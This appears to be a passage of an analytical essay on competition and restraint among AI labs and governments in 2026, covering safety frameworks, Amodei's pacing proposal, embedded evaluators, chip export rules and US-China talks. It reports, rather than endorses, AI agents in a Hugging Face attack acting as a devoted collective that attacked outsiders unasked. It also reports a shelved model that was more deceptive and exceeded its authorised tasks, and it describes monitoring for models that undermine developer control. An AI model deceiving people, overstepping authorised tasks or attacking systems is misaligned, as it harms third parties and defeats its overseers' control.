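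The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one. A rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds by about 2.4 in a simple version of the analysis and by a little under 2 in fuller versions. The effect was smaller in another analysis, of a type planned in advance, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had chosen Safe, but this was significant in one version of the main analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113).

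If the leaders of AI companies tend to match what they see their rivals do, a cautious lab influences them through its visible actions. Seeing it rush would encourage rivals to rush too, while seeing it hold back might encourage them to do the same. Since launches are easier to see than internal reviews, even a careful lab may mostly encourage speed.

The experiment cannot test safety culture because each company had only one player. Players also risked only their own earnings, whereas a real catastrophe would hurt the losers of the race too. This wider harm might make people more careful, or it might just make them want to win.

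### Safety rules that depend on rivals

A written safety framework should make a company's caution easier for rivals to see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published one that specifies which safeguards a model needs if it has dangerous capabilities. All three have at some point made their restraint depend on what other developers do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is vaguer. The company treats its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and whether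 it adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed its pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that, under the new policy, the company promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

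Such conditions can be made in good faith. Goren and Bornstein's peaceful teams also held back only as long as their opponents did. A condition that rivals can see and trust gives them a reason to behave well. OpenAI's condition has the advantage of depending on a release, which is public.

If labs may weaken their safeguards when a rival's are weaker, the least careful developer can set the level for everyone. Suppose three labs' safeguards each score 8 out of 10, and each lab allows itself to drop to one point above the laxest rival. If a newcomer releases a dangerous model with a score of 3, all three may fall to 4. OpenAI's test of overall risk could prevent this if the company applied it strictly, but OpenAI itself decides whether the test is met. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors works in the other direction, because it obliges Anthropic to improve when another lab does.

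A duty to delay only when in the lead has a different weakness. When two labs are almost level, each may think the other is slightly ahead, and then neither has to delay. If the danger comes mainly from haste, a delay would be most useful in a close race. The condition does make sense for a lab that believes its pause would hand the lead to someone more reckless, which is the assumption behind the break-even example.

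### Holding back a model, or leaving the company

OpenAI showed rare and costly restraint in September 2026. It abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

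The decision shows that at least one safety test could stop a major product, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers do not want an agent that deceives them, and after the Hugging Face break-in, another incident would have been very damaging. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. If that model was the replacement, the delay lasted only weeks. A harder test of the company's safety culture would be a model that sells well and behaves well with customers but that the safety staff do not trust.

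Investors add to the pressure. Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering, which is further evidence of restraint, although the delay does not necessarily slow research.

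By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Both accounts may be accurate, because a company can have a test that stops a bad model and still have a culture in which people hesitate to raise problems earlier. Robinson's criticism is worth taking seriously because someone in his job would see how test results reached the public, but a departing employee may also generalise from a personal dispute.

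Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon after his resignation, and that the company had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". It is a good sign for a safety culture when staff can publicly agree with a critic and keep their jobs, but allowing this requires little of the company if the work continues at the same pace. Coxon told Time that many colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

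On 8 October, Bengio urged people who truly prioritise safety to leave the frontier labs. He accepts that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told readers that it and similar groups lack time and "people like you".

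When researchers leave a lab over safety concerns, their departure should slow the lab down, but it also weakens internal resistance to risky launches. In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers, 300 would support delaying a risky launch. If 200 of those 300 leave, the lab loses a fifth of its researchers, and supporters of delay fall from 30 percent of the staff to 12.5 percent. If the lab then replaces all 200 with people who do not share their concerns, the share falls to 10 percent and the lab soon regains its speed. Bengio's advice therefore works best for people who are hard to replace and have little influence where they are, and worst for someone who can block a launch.

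A public resignation can also influence people outside the company. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and within days the heads of the leading labs were calling for a slowdown. But each person can resign only once, and later resignations may attract less attention.

OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated as CEO in November 2023 by threatening to leave together, and hardly any of them had to go. Safety-minded employees could make a similar threat by pledging to stay if their company met a stated safety standard and to leave if it did not. The pledge would work only if enough people signed it and the company could not easily replace them. Those who left would also have to avoid joining rival labs, or they would just help those labs race instead.

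## Cooperation among leading AI companies

A lab has little reason to slow down alone, but on 12 September 2026 the heads of four leading American AI companies publicly endorsed a slower pace for all of them.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, started it that morning with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, because models now help to build their successors. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents acted as what Amodei calls a "fanatically devoted collective". Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and attacked outsiders without being asked to. This looks like parochial altruism, although its causes may be quite different from those in people. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable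 swarm could take over the entire internet.

By "pacing" Amodei does not mean halting. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
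2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit the evaluators. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any later promise and compares them to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks.

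ABC News reports that Amodei also ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release for risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei likens that limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but let each country keep its deterrent.

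Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), replied "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. He had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, was more guarded, writing that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of the three specified a speed in his reply, so the four men may have had very different slowdowns in mind.

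Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough for both to slow down, they are in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The evaluators could provide that assurance, so they matter more than the endorsements.

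### How a lead over China limits the slowdown

Amodei asks the labs to show restraint towards each other while they and their governments keep competing with China. In the essay, he says the labs could coordinate a slowdown without losing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead, but he warns that if American companies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says he also supports export controls on advanced chips and stronger measures against distillation (training one model on another's answers).

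A made-up example shows how these two parts of the plan interact. Suppose American labs are 8 months ahead, measured in months of progress at their full speed, and then slow to half speed. If Chinese labs advance at the Americans' old full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 16 months. In that time, the American labs make progress that would have taken 8 months at full speed, which gives them 8 extra months for safety work. The extra time equals the original lead, whether the labs slow down a lot for a short time or a little for a long time.

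If Chinese labs move at a different speed, the gain changes.

| Chinese labs' speed, as a share of American full speed | Months until they catch up | Extra months for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 110% | 13 | 7 |
| 100% | 16 | 8 |
| 80% | 27 | 13 |
| 50% | Never | No limit |

If chip controls cut the Chinese labs' speed to 80 percent, American labs get 13 extra months instead of 8. Competition between countries then makes it easier for companies to show restraint. But if China's government responds to the controls by spending so much on AI that its labs reach 110 percent, American labs have less time than they would without controls. The scenario in the last row requires Chinese labs to slow down too, presumably by agreement, and hostile measures could make such an agreement harder to reach.

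The calculation assumes that Chinese labs learn nothing from American models. If they do learn from them, delaying American releases would slow both sides and make the lead last longer.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead concerns, how long it would have to last, and how China would react if America got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. An early indication of China's reaction came on 14 September, when Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, asked about Amodei's argument, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. This public rebuke does not rule out private talks, but it suggests that Chinese officials noticed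 the plan's competitive half at least as much as its restraint.

### Whether the pledges shut out smaller rivals

The outsiders may also include smaller companies in the labs' own countries. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objects that a few firms would write the rules, protected by an antitrust waiver. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then tend to pay more for less. A shared limit on AI development could count as such an agreement, and a waiver would allow it. The companies could also use their meetings about a safe pace of development to learn when their rivals plan to launch.

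Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, though he welcomed a federal framework. This is true of inviting evaluators, which any company can do by itself, but it leaves open how rivals could lawfully agree to limit the speed of AI development. If a law set the limit, the companies would not need an exemption, because they would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. Large companies could still lobby over the law's wording.

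David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, called the proposal regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry's interests. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But refusing would not prove bad faith, because a sincere lab might still be afraid to slow down first. A lab that slowed down despite real losses would give much better evidence of its sincerity.

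In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was already winning the AI race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down.

Chinese analysts made two accusations in Global Times, one about motive and one about effect, and either could be true without the other. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leading companies want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University said established companies can absorb the cost of tests and audits, while newcomers would struggle.

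The evidence about the author's motive is weak. Global Times notes that the essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans for a stock offering that could raise $100 billion, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power. But the essay also followed Jacob Coxon's resignation and the details of the Hugging Face attack, so a sincere author might have published it that same week. A warning that AI could take over the internet also seems unlikely to please investors, and AI stocks fell after the pledges.

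The effect depends on the design of the rules. If tests and evaluators cost every company $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20 percent for one with $100 million. Rules that apply only at the frontier would exempt the smaller company until it reached the frontier. Limiting the rate of improvement of only the most capable models would help newcomers, because the leaders would have to wait while others caught up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. If the rules held every company to the same rate of improvement, they would preserve the existing ranking. Even a reader who trusts Amodei completely therefore has reason to check which kind of limit a law contains.

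Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. His follow-up essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes a way to influence rivals that needs neither a law nor a waiver. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Competition for staff can therefore spread practices without an agreement between companies, but only practices that recruits value. Amodei also concedes that being ahead strengthens this influence but speeds up the whole field.

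### Evaluators and redactions

On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On that reading, the companies accepted some inspection but no limit on how fast they develop AI.

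Anthropic went further by giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The pledge does not fully explain this access, because METR staff began work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before the essay. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives that date and reports that the METR team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times, studied internal data on computing power and headcount, and took no payment.

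METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Any pact between competing labs is hard to verify because the details that would prove how fast a lab is moving may also help its rivals move faster. Redacting those details can be responsible but still leave rivals unable to check the lab's promises themselves. They have to trust the evaluator instead, so it helps that METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them.

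METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also partly disagrees with Anthropic, METR's host. It accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's programme came later and is narrower. The company named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards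 a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. In the NPR article, OpenAI responds that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

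Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still disclose the refusal.

The four assessments concern how OpenAI's models behave and how well the company monitors them. They could reassure the public about safety, but Anthropic could not use them to check whether OpenAI had slowed down. METR's study of Anthropic did measure pace, so it is closer to what the labs would need for an agreement.

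### Anthropic's waiting period

The limit on pace was still a proposal eleven weeks after the pledges. On 30 November, Amodei offered "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House had been considering whether to make its accord binding. But at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

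Anthropic took up part of Sacks's dare. It promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

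A hypothetical example shows how much the length of the wait matters. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every 120 days, and each one lets it do research 1.5 times as fast as the last. If the lab uses the new model at once, it gets 180 days' worth of research at the old speed before the next model arrives. A 14-day wait would reduce this by 4 percent, to 173 days' worth, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it by 17 to 25 percent.

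Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait severely inadequate. On Häggström's optimistic assumption that dangerous self-improvement is six generations of Anthropic's models away, the waits would total 84 days. Amodei called the period a "first small step" and an experiment. The delay in pretraining probably sets Anthropic back more, although outsiders cannot tell whether the November date was ever realistic. Anthropic's stock rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have liked the caution, or they may have concluded, as Häggström did, that it would barely slow the company down.

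### Why releases cannot show whether the labs slowed down

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in between. The release of two major models in under three months could be cited as evidence that pledges had little effect, and the shelved model as evidence that they had some, but it is unknown what OpenAI would have released if nobody had made any pledges.

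Outsiders cannot see how fast a lab would have improved without restraint, and this matters most when the technology is speeding up. Suppose a lab used to improve by 10 points a year on some test, and AI-assisted research would now let it improve by 25. If it limits itself to 20, it is improving a fifth more slowly than it could, but outsiders see that its pace has doubled.

Something like this may be happening at Anthropic. METR estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. For all developers, it estimates 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration. These figures show that progress had sped up by the autumn, but they cannot be used to test the pledges, because the acceleration began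 in late 2025 and METR's work at Anthropic ended less than seven weeks after Amodei's essay.

Release dates have other defects as a measure. A model that came out in November probably began training before September. Successive version numbers don't represent equal amounts of progress. A lab can also stop releasing models and use its newest one internally to build the next, so development could speed up even when nothing is released.

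A better test would compare a lab's conduct with plans it recorded before the pledge. Evaluators with access to schedules and computing budgets could check whether a training run started later or used fewer chips than managers intended. OpenAI has also released data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, which lets outsiders follow progress without relying on launches. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent sign. But even with a long record of progress, someone still has to estimate what the trend would have been without restraint.

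### Sharing safety methods, stopping copycats and keeping secrets

The labs have cooperated in ways that require less of them than a slowdown would. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to collaborate on safety research and good practices. Warning a rival about a dangerous flaw resembles contributing to the harmless pool in Halevy's experiments, because it can help one company without hurting another. But if members share such warnings only with each other, membership becomes a competitive advantage, and a small company outside the group has to find the same flaws on its own.

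Joint action against distillation would harm outsiders more directly. If American labs shared records of accounts that seemed to be copying their models, each lab would be protecting itself, so none would have much reason to free ride. Chinese companies would lose a cheap way to catch up, and customers might lose some low-cost models. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, according to the company's spring 2026 report, as cited by Global Times. Yet in the calculation above, anything that slows Chinese labs also gives American labs more time for restraint, though they could use that time to pursue profit instead of safety.

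On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on cryptography. Each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their techniques. This cooperation between rivals also serves the collective interest, because it protects people far outside the two companies. It was much easier than slowing down, since both companies already had such a discovery and neither lost ground to the other by keeping quiet. The same discretion could give the United States an advantage over other countries, because its government learned of the weaknesses before the public did and could begin protecting its own networks or looking for ways into others'.

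## National AI strategies

The day after Amodei called for a slower pace, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States leads China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins," according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

When people in a country agree that it should win the AI race, their government can raise money and build data centres faster, but it may also have less to offer a rival. In Putnam's terms, its win-set, the range of international agreements that would gain approval at home, shrinks. Suppose the United States leads China by 8 months and the US government's supporters insist on keeping a lead of at least 3 months. The government can then accept a delay of up to 5 months that China does not match. If its supporters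 insist on keeping 7 months, it can accept a delay of only 1 month. If the Chinese government required at least 4 months of American delay in exchange for admitting inspectors, the two governments could reach a deal in the first case but not in the second.

### Two plans published three days apart

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan compares AI to the space race. The administration intends to win by removing regulation, building data centres and power supplies, and exporting American AI to allies while tightening controls on chips. The plan also recommends researching how AI models work and how to control them, and testing the most capable models for national security risks, but none of these measures would require companies to slow down.

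China's government published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* on 26 July, at a conference in Shanghai. It calls for cooperation through the United Nations, common safety standards, open-source technology and help for developing countries. A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an industrial policy called AI Plus, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China addressed its call for cooperation to foreigners and its targets to domestic industry, while the American plan addresses both audiences.

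Each government's position suits its own country's interests, since the leading country has the most to lose from shared limits and the trailing country has the most to gain from shared technology. It is therefore hard to tell from the documents alone whether either government would keep to a limit that went against its interests.

### What the two leaders agreed to

Trump publicly left little room for a deal with China on AI. On 24 September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Yet the two governments had just held their first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI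 safety channel* (2026) reports that the talks also led to an agreement to create a channel for AI safety.

The two leaders met again in November in Shenzhen, where Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Prokerala, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two men had agreed on one point, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen points out that neither side has explained how this will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

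Neither the safety channel nor the military understanding requires a country to slow its AI development. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs still needed to keep their lead. A narrow win-set would produce agreements like these. They may still be useful, because countries could later use a working channel to warn each other about an accident or work out a harder bargain.

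But it is not clear that opinion at home limits Trump. On 9 November, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* that he had told CBS in an interview "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, provided they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Ten days later, in front of foreign leaders, he took a harder line. If his supporters forbade concessions, he would have more reason to sound tough at home than abroad. He may distinguish between American safeguards, which he could control, and international rules, which he could not. He may also believe that winning is the best protection against the risks, as he suggested in Ireland.

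### Chips and the companies that sell them

The United States loosened and then tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips within a single year. In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China, and began to consider each application separately, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In November, it closed a gap that had let Chinese labs rent advanced chips in somebody else's data centre. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that sellers had already needed a licence since 2023 to ship such chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a third country.

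The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800 based on Nvidia's published specifications, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips, a small fraction of what a lab needs to train a frontier model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies there.

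A chip maker or data-centre operator that complies gives up sales so that the country can keep its lead. American labs that compete with Chinese ones gain from the same rule without that loss. Departments also disagreed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although the bureau belongs to the Commerce Department. Bessent had made public his differences with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, but he played them down after the Shenzhen meeting.

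China's companies and government also want different things from chips. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s as they tried to build their own supply, an effort he thought was many years behind. A lab that wants to train a better model this year would presumably prefer the H200. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Companies that obey such an order cooperate at the national level but end up with worse models. Another possible explanation for the low H200 orders, though, is that labs that could rent chips abroad had less need to import them.

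### American companies that use Chinese models

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, have used Chinese open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and adapt. The companies used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigated the three companies for seven months with a select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In findings published on 20 November, it concluded that American companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model can match their price and performance.

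The committee compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress heard a warning about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. An AI model would be harder to remove, because developers can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

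On the committee's view of the national interest, each of these companies is free riding. Suppose 1,000 companies could each save $1 million a year by switching to a Chinese model, and each switch cost the country $2 million through future dependence, spread evenly over all 1,000. A company that switched would save $1 million and bear only $2,000 of the harm. All of them would switch, and each would end up $1 million worse off than if none had. Appeals to patriotism would have to outweigh the $998,000 each company gains by switching. An American model at the same price would remove that incentive, and building one is the committee's first recommendation. Congress had already taken up a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

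If the harm is $500,000 per company instead of $2 million, the example reverses and the country gains whenever a company switches. The committee did not quantify the harm, and its chairs have political reasons to stress it. Their evidence on security is stronger. By their account, an American developer found in September that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars.

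Companies that rely on Chinese models could weaken the unity around winning, since they would lose from a complete break with China. But they differ from Putnam's silent allies at Bonn, who wanted the policy that foreigners were asking for. These companies want cheap, capable models they can download, so they have reason to favour trade with China but would also have reason to oppose an international limit on publishing the most dangerous models.

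The committee sees the spread of open models as Chinese state policy. It quotes a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and says that leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses with the help of state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. But it also reports signs that the interests of the developers and the government may diverge. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, which suggests that the developers want revenue. Beijing, meanwhile, has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, which would protect a national asset but take customers away from the developers.

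### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could do harm whether or not a race was under way. Such language could discourage open discussion of safety and persuade each side that the other was already racing.

The best evidence that a label can change behaviour comes from laboratory experiments. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had people play the same prisoner's dilemma under two names. About two thirds cooperated when it was called the Community Game, and about one third when it was called the Wall Street Game. Changing the wording in Weisel and Zultan's experiment in Jena had a similarly large effect. But people in such experiments have little other information. Governments can count chips and test each other's models, so a label should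 influence them less where they have good information and more where they have to guess at intentions.

Some of the guesses are poor. Trump told CBS that China had no restrictions on AI, but since 2023 China has required security assessments for many generative AI services offered to the public. Those rules are mostly about content and would not slow a secret military project, but an American who believes that China regulates nothing will see less point in talking. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem. Such fear can turn an assurance game into a race, and China's angry response to the labs' slowdown proposal shows that either country can feel it.

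Calling the rivalry something else would not make Zhipu's model less capable, and the two countries would still compete for chips, customers and military advantage. But "whoever wins AI wins" is a stronger claim than that they compete. It implies a finish line and a prize that cannot be shared, whereas two countries can compete in car making for a century without either one winning. In a contest model, race language therefore matters mainly through the value each side puts on the prize, and people can exaggerate that value even when the rival is real.

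The autumn's events fit a modest version of the self-fulfilling account. Trump's language did not prevent the safety channel or the military understanding, so talk of winning evidently does not rule out agreements that require few concessions. It is unknown whether it blocked an agreement that required major concessions, since neither government is known to have offered one. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A better test would be whether one country changes its spending or export controls after the other changes only its language. Such cases are rare because governments tend to change their language and their policies at the same time.

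### State involvement in 43 simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* offers some evidence on what happens when governments join an AI race, but its games took place between September 2020 and July 2024, before the models, chip rules and summits of 2026. In the game, a tabletop exercise called Intelligence Rising, teams of usually two or three people play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. They try to build AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

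Blocs usually formed along national lines. The players representing the Chinese government and company often sat and planned their moves together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. The American government's players spent the early turns trying to win over the American companies, which acted without their government's knowledge much more often than the Chinese companies did.

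When neither government did much, American companies tended to get ahead and often neglected safety, and China sometimes responded with force. When only China's government was heavily involved, the race was closer. More realistic games often led to negotiations near the end, which usually failed under time pressure. If the sides did agree to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, the facilitators secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

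National unity alone did not make the games safer. State involvement did help companies cooperate, which they rarely did unless the state intervened through nationalisation or a public-private partnership. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification. Even then, a roll of the dice usually decided whether the technology was safe.

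These findings describe what informed people expected at the time. The evidence consists of recollections from three facilitators, who also helped to design the game and write the study. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Of the 35 games played in person, 21 were in Britain and none was in China. When a team of mostly Western players treats Beijing and Tencent as one actor, it reveals its assumptions about China. The disputes over imported chips and open models suggest that treating them as one actor is too simple.

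### Merging the labs into one national project

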